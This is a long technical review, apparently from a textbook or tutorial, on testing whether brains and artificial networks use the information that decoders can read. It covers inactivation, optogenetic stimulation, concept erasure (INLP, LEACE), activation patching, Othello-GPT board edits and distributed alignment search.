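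The low-gamma result is the more informative of the two. Because neurons in MT and V4 were not firing, the signal must have come from somewhere else, perhaps as feedback from areas that form the decision. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that it could also be noise that MT and V4 share with other sensory areas that do influence the choice. Before the injection, the same input could have affected the choice by changing how MT and V4 neurons fired.

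The high-gamma result is weaker evidence of causation than it appears. High-gamma activity closely follows local firing, so it should lose its choice signal when firing stops, even if no later area uses that firing. The effects of any feedback that acts by making local neurons fire would disappear too. Hou and colleagues point out that a decoder could still identify the stimulus from high-gamma activity about as well as before, so the drug had not simply erased the signal. But in MT, that decoder was right on only 57% of trials before the injection and 52% afterwards.

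The study also weakens the argument that the timing of choice signals can distinguish readout from feedback. Before muscimol, the high-gamma signal emerged about 101 milliseconds after the stimulus and the low-gamma signal about 110 milliseconds after. This difference was too small to be reliable, so timing alone, without the drug, would not have separated the two signals.

### Why an effect can mislead too

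When silencing an area changes behaviour, the cause may be altered activity elsewhere in the brain. Stine and colleagues injected a drug to silence part of the superior colliculus, which helps to generate eye movements, while recording from LIP. Although the drug did not reach LIP, neurons there fired for longer before each choice of the target on the affected side, and their firing rate reached 26.4 spikes per second instead of 20.6.

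Stine and colleagues could still interpret their result because they had predicted an unusual combination of effects. They proposed that the superior colliculus detects when the running total in LIP reaches its limit. If so, silencing the colliculus on one side should raise that limit for one of the two choices. The monkey should then make that choice less often and more slowly, and its choices should depend more steeply on the strength of the motion, because it would gather more evidence before committing. They observed all three effects. Many kinds of damage could make an animal slower or biased, but few would also make it more sensitive to the evidence.

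The spread of an injected drug adds uncertainty. A small injection may leave enough of an area working to hide its role, while a large one may reach a neighbouring area. Christopoulos and colleagues injected a dye visible in a brain scanner to estimate how far their drug would spread. The dye stayed mostly in the upper part of LIP, but in one monkey some reached the lower part, which may have a different function.

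### Lesions in a system that engineers understand

Nobody knows how a monkey's brain makes these decisions, so researchers can't directly check whether silencing leads them to the correct explanation. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran the check instead on the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. They accurately simulated every wire and each of its 3,510 transistors, and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

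They removed transistors one at a time and recorded whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing one of the remaining transistors sometimes stopped only one game, so a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that the chip has transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

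The processor has no transistors dedicated to a particular game. Each transistor is part of a simple circuit, such as one that adds two binary digits, and a program may or may not depend on that circuit. Jonas and Kording called their result "grossly misleading" and doubted that it would carry over to other games. The 1,565 transistors that could be disabled with no effect are as hard to interpret, because another game, or a later stage of the same one, might have needed them.

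The chip should have been an easy case because the simulation removes exactly one part at a time, gives the same result on every run, and cannot compensate. The failure came from the choice of behaviour, because starting a game uses many functions at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have revealed more if the chip had performed a single mathematical operation repeatedly.

This criticism applies less to the research on MT. Newsome and colleagues chose a task that depends on one variable, and they already knew which value of that variable each stimulated column preferred. They could therefore predict the direction in which stimulation would shift the monkey's choices. Jonas and Kording's lesions tested no such prediction. The criticism applies more to research on LIP, because choosing where to look depends on attention, memory and planning as well as on evidence about motion.

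### Stimulating chosen neurons with light

The columns in MT made the 1990 experiment possible, because an electrode could activate a group of neurons with similar preferences. In the primary visual cortex of the mouse, neurons that prefer different orientations are mixed together, so a current would activate all of them. Researchers can use light to activate them separately. They give the neurons one gene for a channel that opens in response to light and another for a protein that glows more brightly when the neuron is active. They use the glow to find which orientation each neuron prefers while the mouse looks at gratings. A hologram then splits a laser beam into many small spots, each aimed at one chosen neuron.

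In 2019, James Marshel, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues used this method in mice that had learned to respond to a grating at one orientation and not at another. Stimulating neurons that preferred one of these orientations led the mice to respond as they would to a grating at that orientation. Both groups of neurons lay in the same small volume of cortex and received the same kind of stimulation, so the difference in behaviour depended on which neurons in the area were active. Silencing the whole area could not have shown this dependence.

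The same year, Luis Carrillo-Reid, Rafael Yuste and colleagues also found that stimulating neurons unrelated to the task while mice viewed a grating made the mice less accurate. Stimulating as few as two well-connected neurons from the relevant group could activate the rest of the group and improve performance. It could also trigger the correct response when no grating was on the screen.

Mice can become very sensitive to artificial activity, which makes stimulation experiments harder to interpret. In 2020, Henry Dalgleish, Michael Häusser and colleagues trained mice to report light stimulation of the cortex that receives touch signals from the whiskers, and the mice could detect the activation of about 14 neurons. A mouse might therefore learn to respond to the stimulation itself. Comparing two patterns that activate the same number of neurons guards against this, as long as the mouse has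 not had the chance to learn a separate response to each pattern.

Researchers also do not fully control the pattern they create. In Marshel and colleagues' experiment, activity spread from the stimulated neurons to many others with similar preferences, so the pattern that drove the behaviour included more neurons than the laser stimulated. When a mouse is looking at a grating, stimulation adds to the response to the grating rather than replacing it. To replace one natural pattern with another, researchers would have to suppress some neurons while exciting others, across all the neurons that carry the signal.

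## Removing decodable information from artificial networks

Inactivating a brain area removes all the information its neurons carry, so a change in behaviour could come from the loss of many variables at once. In an artificial network, researchers can read and change every activation exactly, so they can try to remove one variable, leave the rest of the activity unchanged, and see whether the network does its task worse.

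### Projecting out a probe's direction

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which aims to remove everything a linear probe can read. A linear probe's output depends only on how far the activation vector h extends along the probe's weight vector w. Subtracting that part of h gives

h̃ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

The weighted sum w·h̃ is zero for every input, so the probe always gives the same answer.

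The decoder in the first section, with weights of 2 and −1, labelled the point (6, 4) "cat" and (3, 3) "dog". Projecting out its direction moves these points to (2.8, 5.6) and (1.8, 3.6), which both have a weighted sum of zero. But a new probe could still separate them, because the cat's point is further from the origin. INLP therefore trains another probe on the projected activations, projects out its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe does better than always choosing the most common label. In this example, the second round moves both points to (0, 0), which also erases anything else they encoded.

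Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word embeddings, using words that the embeddings associated with men or with women. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first, but was only 49.3% accurate after 35 rounds of INLP. A nonlinear classifier still reached 85.0%, since INLP removes only information that a linear probe can decode.

The gender information was spread over many directions. A linear classifier was still 80.7% accurate after the removal of ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", but only 54.4% accurate after the removal of ten learned by INLP.

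### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to find out which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They removed one property at a time from BERT's last-layer vectors, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In their main test, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so BERT was right 94% of the time before any removal.

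Any large change to the activations might harm BERT's predictions, so as a control the researchers also removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Majority class | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (a word's grammatical relation to another) | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
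| Fine part of speech (45 tags) | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech (12 tags) | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information did not reduce word-prediction accuracy. Removing coarse part of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy to 62%, while removing 264 random directions lowered it only to 90%.

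In a second control, the researchers gave the removed labels back to the network and retrained its output stage. If the removal had destroyed only the intended property, the labels should have restored performance. Accuracy rose to 97.3% for coarse part of speech, but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, so INLP must have removed other useful information besides the dependency labels. Adding labels and retraining improved accuracy by three or four points even when nothing had been removed, so these scores are not directly comparable with the original 94%.

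The errors also fit the property that was removed. In a version of the test that hid the word from BERT, removing coarse part of speech reduced accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Knowing the part of speech narrows the choice to a few words for a conjunction, but to thousands for a noun. After the removal, BERT often replaced grammatical words with words of another kind, such as "and" with "rotate".

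### What the BERT results can support

The result for dependency labels is weak evidence. BERT lost 87 percentage points when INLP removed 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions, but it lost 82 points when 738 random directions were removed instead.

Elazar and colleagues also reported that a property's probe accuracy did not correlate with its importance for word prediction (p = 0.87). However, they compared only six properties. With that few, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the test could have detected only a nearly perfect relationship. They also caution that INLP removed different numbers of directions for different properties, which makes it hard to rank the properties by importance.

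The result for phrase boundaries is more informative, because one clear counterexample is enough to show that a network need not use what a probe can read. This result is consistent with Ravichander and colleagues' finding that networks encode tense even when their task does not require it. But it applies only to BERT's last layer. When the researchers hid the word and removed phrase boundaries from earlier layers, word prediction worsened most for layers 5 to 7. BERT may use phrase boundaries in those layers and then only carry them forward.

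After a property is removed from an early layer, later layers can make it linearly decodable again. When the researchers removed coarse part of speech from any of the first seven layers, with the word visible in the input, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. Other parts of a brain can similarly compensate for a silenced area. As Barez and colleagues warn, unchanged performance after a removal doesn't show that a network had no use for the information.

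### LEACE and the condition of equal averages

INLP does so much damage partly because it keeps removing directions until its probes fail. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly what has to change. They proved that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every label:

E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every label i,

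where X is the activation vector and Z is the label.

The proof covers any convex loss, including those researchers normally use to train probes. A linear probe's average output for a label equals its output for that label's average activation. With a convex loss, varying the output around that average cannot reduce the expected loss. So if every label has the same average activation, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant output.

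Many transformations make the averages equal. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) is the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions that correlate with the label, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from the original activation.

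To see how this differs from INLP, suppose one unit holds z + n and a second holds n, where z is +1 or −1 and n is independent noise with the same variance as z. Subtracting the second unit from the first gives z exactly, so INLP's first probe has weights (1, −1). The table also includes mean projection, a simpler method that removes the direction connecting the two labels' mean activations.

| Method | First unit | Second unit |
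|---|---|---|
| No removal | z + n | n |
| INLP, first round | n + z/2 | n + z/2 |
| INLP, second round | 0 | 0 |
| Mean projection | 0 | n |
| LEACE | n | n |

INLP leaves some of z after its first round and erases everything in its second. Mean projection removes z but also removes the noise in the first unit. LEACE removes only z.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that a single mean projection hid gender information from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the rest of the embedding less.

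*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) then repeated part of the BERT experiment with all three methods. The table gives word-prediction accuracy for two of them. The starting accuracy was 94.1%.

| Property | INLP | Random removal to match INLP | LEACE | Random removal to match LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
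| Fine part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so the results provide no evidence that BERT uses those two properties. With LEACE, targeted removal always did more damage than random removal, which is stronger evidence of use, but the effects were much smaller. Removing dependency labels lowered BERT's score by 7 points with LEACE, compared with 85 with INLP, and removing coarse part of speech lowered it by 4 points, compared with 21.

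With more precise removal, Belrose and colleagues could also erase a property from every layer in turn, so that later layers could not easily restore it. They call this concept scrubbing. Scrubbing part of speech from the language model LLaMA-7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions had no measurable effect. An earlier erasure method, SAL, raised the loss to 3.24 bits, so a researcher using only SAL would have overestimated how much LLaMA-7B relies on part of speech.

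Even LEACE may do more than remove part-of-speech information. After scrubbing, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model had a loss of 3.20 bits, compared with 2.66 for a predictor that uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to match that predictor.

LEACE's guarantee does not cover nonlinear probes, and Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can protect a property from all nonlinear probes without destroying other information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages do not prevent even a linear score from ranking one group above another. Suppose one group has the values −1, −1 and 2, and every member of the other has the value 0. Both averages are 0, but a random member of the second group has a higher value than a random member of the first with probability 2/3. A threshold between −1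 and 0 would classify five-sixths of a balanced sample correctly.

### Removing features that correlate with the property

Removing a target property can also delete correlated information that the network uses. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the target has its own features and a probe could decode it perfectly from those features alone.

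The reason lies in how researchers train the probes. INLP commonly uses probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. Suppose a layer stores a task feature m and a concept p in separate units. The network's answer is the sign of m, so it never uses p. A researcher trains a probe to predict the sign of p from these four points:

| Activations (m, p) | Distance from boundary with weights (0, 1) | Distance from boundary with weights (1, 1) | Activations after projecting out (1, 1) |
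|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 | (0, 0) |
| (−1, 3) | 3 | 1.4 | (−2, 2) |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.4 | (0, 0) |
| (1, −3) | 3 | 1.4 | (2, −2) |

Both sets of weights classify p perfectly, but training selects (1, 1) because the nearest point is then 1.4 from the boundary instead of 1. Projecting out that direction leaves the network unable to answer for two of the four points, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network had been using p.

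Kumar and colleagues found the same error in trained networks. They trained classifiers on data in which a concept never varied, so that the classifiers would not learn to use it. In one experiment, the task was to judge whether one sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of a negation word such as "never". INLP should have had no effect on these classifiers, but whenever negation correlated with the correct answer in the data given to INLP, repeated rounds reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

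Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In an experiment with artificial texts, the researchers stopped it as soon as performance began to fall. The classifier's output still depended more on the concept than before INLP, because projection had mixed the concept into the task feature.

Removing random directions controls for how much a researcher removes, but it doesn't detect this kind of error, because random directions are unlikely to line up with the task feature that correlates with the concept.

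LEACE would avoid the error in the four-point example, because m has the same average for both signs of p, but it would still make the error in case B of the toy system, where the layer stores s and z but the output depends only on s. Because s equals z on 90% of trials, s averages 0.8 when z is 1 and −0.8 when z is −1. To make these averages equal, LEACE has to replace s with s − 0.8z. When s and z are both 1, the output falls from 1 to 0.2, even though the system never used z. The researcher could prevent this by fitting LEACE to inputs on which s and z vary independently, but such inputs are hard to find for many properties of natural text.

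### Measuring what an intervention changes

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed checking an intervention before drawing conclusions from its effects. They wanted to know whether it fully changed the target property, which they call completeness, and whether it left other properties alone, which they call selectivity. (This is not the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang measured with control tasks.)

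They tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where BERT has to prefer "locks" to "lock". The target property was the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and the property to preserve was the grammatical number of the nearby noun, "keys". They measured both with separate validation probes, trained on data in which the two numbers varied independently.

After a perfect removal, the validation probe for the subject should give singular and plural a probability of 50% each. Completeness falls from 1 towards 0 as the probe becomes more certain. For example, a probe that still gives one answer a probability of 90% yields a completeness of 0.2. Selectivity falls as the output of the other validation probe moves away from its original value. Canby and colleagues combine the two into a single score:

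reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

These are the results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting. RLACE is another linear removal method. AlterRep uses linear probes and FGSM uses nonlinear probes to change the subject's number to the opposite value instead of removing it.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
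|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (removal) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (removal) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep (reversal) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (reversal) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

INLP and AlterRep use the same linear probes, so the large difference between their results must come from what they do with those probes. INLP removes number, while AlterRep reverses it. Canby and colleagues point out that every English noun is either singular or plural, so removing number creates activations that no sentence would produce. Reversing the number of "boy" creates activations that resemble those for "boys".

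This explanation also makes the low completeness scores harder to interpret. The validation probes were never trained on activations without number information, so a confident prediction does not prove that the information remained. The network's later layers were not trained on such activations either, so some of the drop in performance after a removal could come from the unfamiliar activations rather than the missing information.

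No method was reliable in every layer. FGSM and similar nonlinear methods scored highest in the first nine layers, and AlterRep in the last three. Canby and colleagues did not test LEACE. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) later applied their measures to other models, comparing four methods on Llama-3-8B and a small Pythia model.

### A truth probe in Gemma-2-9B

Researchers can also remove parts of the activity that they did not find with a probe. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few features:

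h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction representing one feature, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature for the current input. Most fᵢ are zero. To remove a feature, a researcher subtracts fᵢdᵢ from the activation and runs the rest of the network on the result.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used this method to examine a truth probe in the language model Gemma-2-9B. As in Long and colleagues' experiments, the model had to label factual statements true or false after being told to answer incorrectly. The paper used an autoencoder with 16,384 features and ranked them once by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's weights, and once by how strongly a small change in the feature would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False".

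The two rankings had only two of their top 16 features in common, and only 22 of their top 200. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both flipped 13% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for 16 random ones. Removing 54 features that ranked high in both flipped 27%.

The flip rate peaked at 31% with 96 shared features removed and fell to 10% with all 126 removed, because some of the lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way.

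The researchers had chosen the shared features partly for their predicted effect on the answer, so their larger effect is not surprising. But predicted effect alone was a poor guide, since removing the 16 features with the highest predicted effect flipped only 5% of answers. The advantage of shared features was smaller on new data. When the researchers chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, removing 28 shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, while removing 28 probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

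The probe's direction does affect the model's output, since removing the whole direction flipped 18% of answers. But the probe's weights were a poor guide to which features produce this effect, because they ignore how active each feature is. Removing 16 features chosen instead by how much they contributed to the probe's output on real inputs flipped 17.6% of answers.

Removing the shared features lowered the model's accuracy from 40% to 33% in a test with 800 statements. Of the 90 answers that flipped, 86 changed from "True" to "False", which Tiwari and colleagues take as a sign that the features have a consistent causal effect. But the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so most flips were bound to go in that direction. The model flipped 12% of its original "True" answers and 4% of its original "False" ones.

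All these figures come from one layer of one model and count only the answers that changed. An answer changes only if the effect of the removal is larger than the model's initial preference for that answer. The model could therefore have used the probe's direction for many of the 82% of answers that stayed the same, as in case C of the toy system.

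## Swapping and adding information in artificial networks

Amnesic probing and similar methods test whether a network uses a variable by removing it from the activations, which can leave activations that no input would produce. Researchers can instead replace some of the activations with ones the network produced for another input. The replaced and unchanged activations then each come from a real input, though their combination may not. If the output changes to match the new value of the variable, something in the swapped activations affects the output. Neuroscientists cannot yet swap neural activity this cleanly, because microstimulation adds to the neurons' existing activity.

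### Activation patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the method with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find out which parts of the model supply the city, a researcher takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and save the activations of one component, such as a single layer.
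2. Run the model on the Colosseum sentence, but overwrite that component's activations with the saved ones.
3. Let the later layers run as usual and read the output.

If the model now outputs "Paris", the component matters for this task. Researchers call this method activation patching and usually repeat it for many components.

A patch transfers everything the component carries. The component in this example might hold the city, or only the name of the landmark, which later layers use to look up the city. The answer would be "Paris" in both cases. Researchers narrow down the possibilities by choosing pairs of inputs that differ as little as possible.

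### A network that counts

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared patching with linear probes in a vision transformer. This kind of network cuts a picture into patches and represents each patch with a vector, called a token. An extra token, the CLS token, collects information about the whole picture. In each layer, a step called attention lets tokens take in information from one another. After the last of the 12 layers, the network computes its answer from the CLS token.

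Huang and Chang trained the network to count one to ten black squares and rectangles, which it did perfectly. They gave it a picture with two objects, A and B, and a copy without B, and it answered 2 for the first and 1 for the second. They swapped tokens between the two runs, one layer at a time, and separately trained probes to read the count from single tokens.

| Token | Layers where a probe read the count with over 90% accuracy | Layers where a swap changed the answer |
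|---|---|---|
| Object B, present in one picture | Final | Early |
| Object A, present in both pictures | Final | Middle |
| CLS | Middle onwards | Final |

In the final layers, the object tokens are like the second value in case B of the toy system, which a probe could read perfectly but which did not affect the output. After the last layer, the object tokens cannot affect the answer, because the network computes it from the CLS token alone.

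The swaps of object A are more surprising. Both pictures contain A, so swapping its token neither adds nor removes an object. Yet when Huang and Chang moved A's middle-layer token from the two-object run into the one-object run, the answer changed from 1 to 2, and the reverse swap changed it from 2 to 1. A's token must therefore carry information about the rest of the picture, even though probes could decode the count from such tokens only weakly.

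These findings are compatible because the probe had to choose among ten counts, whereas the swap only had to change the answer from 1 to 2. A probe would do badly on a token that recorded only "there is something else in the picture", but swapping in that token would still work well. Results from pictures with more objects fit this explanation. When Huang and Chang moved a rectangle's token from a three-object picture into a picture with only the rectangle, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3. With a four-object picture, moving the tokens for the rectangle and one square raised the answer to 3 in some layers, and no combination they tried raised it to 4.

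The probes may also have missed information that was there. Huang and Chang trained them on about 750 pictures, with one token of each type per picture, and each token has 768 values. The count could also be in a nonlinear format that later layers can use but a linear probe cannot decode. When information is weakly decodable from a token but patching the token has a strong effect, it is therefore worth trying other labels and probes before concluding that the token lacks the information. Patching shows that the token matters, but not which of its 768 values matter or what they mean.

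The CLS token showed the opposite pattern. In the middle layers, a probe could read the count from it with over 90% accuracy, but swapping the token did not change the answer. The network could still be using the count stored there. Huang and Chang suggest that attention in later layers keeps writing information into the CLS token from the object tokens, which still come from the original picture, and this would overwrite the swap. They call this explanation preliminary.

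### A small signal with a large effect

A direction can also affect behaviour while accounting for very little of a layer's activity. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found an example in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both text and images. They calculated the direction between its average text vector and average image vector, then removed it while the model answered text-only questions.

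Removing the direction from the sixth layer lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on a task about following directions in space and raised it by 5.6 points on logical expressions. The direction accounted for 0.14% of the variation in that layer's activations. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect, and neither did directions chosen to remove a similar amount of activity. This is a real example of the version of case C in which the layer stored 0.01z and the output weight was 50.

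The same study found the opposite mismatch in another model, BAGEL, which has separate routes for understanding and generating images. A probe reached 73% accuracy along the text–image direction of the understanding route, but removing that direction did not harm spatial tasks more than logical ones. Removing the corresponding direction from the generation route did harm spatial tasks more.

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

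Patching requires a second input with the desired value of the variable. With a good enough probe, researchers can instead write a new value directly into the activations. The best-known demonstration uses the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

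Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games of Othello. The training data listed only the squares played in each game, without the board or the rules. On new games, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization could not explain this, because another copy, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on new games.

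They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty.

| Probe | Lowest error, untrained network | Lowest error, trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

Because the nonlinear probe did badly on the untrained network, it had not simply worked out the board from the list of moves by itself. To test whether Othello-GPT uses the board, Li and colleagues reversed the usual training procedure. They kept the nonlinear probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activations until the probe reported a different board:

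x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here x is the activation vector, p(x) is the probe's output, B′ is the board with one square changed, L is the probe's loss, and α is the size of each adjustment. They edited several layers in succession because later layers otherwise used unedited information and partly undid the edit.

Changing one disc makes some moves legal and others illegal. The researchers compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the model's top N predictions, counting both the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it included. Over 1,000 positions, the edited model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the unedited predictions. In another 1,000 cases, where the edit produced a board that could never arise in legal play, the average was 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it.

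This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the information than a drop in performance after the information is removed. General damage to the activations could make the predictions worse, but it would be very unlikely to produce the right set of moves for a particular new board. The model also could not have learned the right moves for the impossible boards from past games, because no game can reach those positions.

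### The later linear account

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe could decode the board from Othello-GPT when it classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Its accuracy reached 99.6%, compared with 75.0% for a linear probe that classified squares as black, white or empty. Li and colleagues had used the black and white labels on the same trained model, and concluded from the failure of linear probes that it represents the board nonlinearly.

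| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black disc | White disc |
| Yours | White disc | Black disc |

If m is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and t is 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's, then the disc's colour is the product m × t. A threshold on a weighted sum of m and t cannot recover that product, just as no such threshold could separate objects A and B in the earlier example of untangling. A layer could therefore hold complete information about colour, as two variables that are each easy to read, and a linear probe for colour would still fail.

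The linear account also made it simpler to edit the board. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's weight vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations in each layer. When they changed a disc's owner, the model made 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without an edit. When they erased a disc, it made 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73. These edits worked at least as well as those made with the nonlinear probe.

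Othello-GPT's representation of the board only partly explains how it chooses moves. From about the middle of the game onwards, the correct legal moves were sometimes readable at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has simpler ways to predict moves once few squares are empty, since most of the remaining squares are then legal. Edits to the board representation still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model still uses it at that stage but may not need it for every prediction.

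### Testing a stated algorithm

In the Othello experiments, researchers knew which moves should follow from an edited board. Interchange interventions apply the same reasoning to any algorithm a researcher can write down. The researcher states which intermediate values the network should compute, swaps the activations that are supposed to hold one of them, and checks whether the output matches the algorithm's.

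Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher hypothesizes that it first computes a + b and then adds c. The researcher runs it on 1, 2 and 3, which gives 6, and on 4, 5 and 7, which gives 16. The researcher then copies some activations from the second run into the first.

| What the swapped activations hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| b + c | 1 + 12 = 13 |
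| The final total | 16 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |

Only an output of 12 supports the hypothesis about these activations. A probe could read a + b perfectly from the activations in the first row, and also from those in the last row if they held an unused copy of the sum.

Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the general strategy "what-then-where" because the researcher begins with an algorithm and then looks for its variables in the network. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) write in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that a score of 100%, which is uncommon in practice, means that the algorithm faithfully describes the network's behaviour under the swaps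 that the researchers performed.

Swapping whole units works only if each variable has units to itself. When a variable is spread over many units that also carry other things, researchers can swap the activity along a single direction:

u′ = u + (u_source·v − u·v) v

Here u is the original activation vector, u_source is the vector from the other run, and v is a direction of length one. The formula replaces the part of u along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged.

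Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the direction automatically. It starts with an arbitrary rotation of the activation space, swaps activity along the rotated axes, and uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation until the network's outputs match the algorithm's. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in transformed coordinates, some of which are left over for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. A later version of DAS, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions each variable needs.

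The paper that introduced DAS, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), reports perfect alignments in two small tasks. One network judged whether things were equal, and the other judged whether one word's meaning implied another's. The direction for "equal" could not be broken down further, but the representation of implication consisted of representations of the individual words. So even a perfect alignment may not show whether the network computes the stated variable or something more basic from which the variable follows.

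DAS also differs from a probe in that researchers train it to change an output rather than predict a label. A DAS direction is expected to change the output on its training pairs, so researchers have to score it on new pairs. Even if it scores well on those, the search could have found a way to change the output that the network does not normally use.

### Reading a signal and writing one

Nanda and colleagues edited the board with the same vectors that they used to read it. That does not always work, for a reason that Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained for brain recordings. In their simplest example, which has the same form as the one that separated LEACE from INLP, two channels record

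x₁ = s + n
x₂ = n

where s is the signal of interest and n is noise, such as a heartbeat. The best decoder is again x₁ − x₂, which gives both channels weights of equal size although the second contains none of the signal.

A decoder can even give more weight to a channel without the signal than to one with it. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two conditions have different averages in the first channel and identical averages in the second, but the noise in the channels is correlated. The optimal decoder gives the second channel twice as much weight as the first. Because the second channel cancels noise, the decoder's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used decoder weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

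They distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal, from a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For any linear decoder, the pattern is

A = Σₓ W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

where W holds the decoder's weights, Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the recorded activity, and Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of the decoder's outputs. With a single decoded variable, the pattern is proportional to Σₓw, the covariance of each channel with the decoder's output. If s and n are independent and both have a variance of 1, the calculation for the first example is

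Σₓw = [2 1; 1 1] × (1, −1) = (1, 0)

which correctly places the signal in the first channel only. Neuroscientists now use this correction for other kinds of recording. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for example, applied it to decoders of magnetic activity before comparing brain regions.

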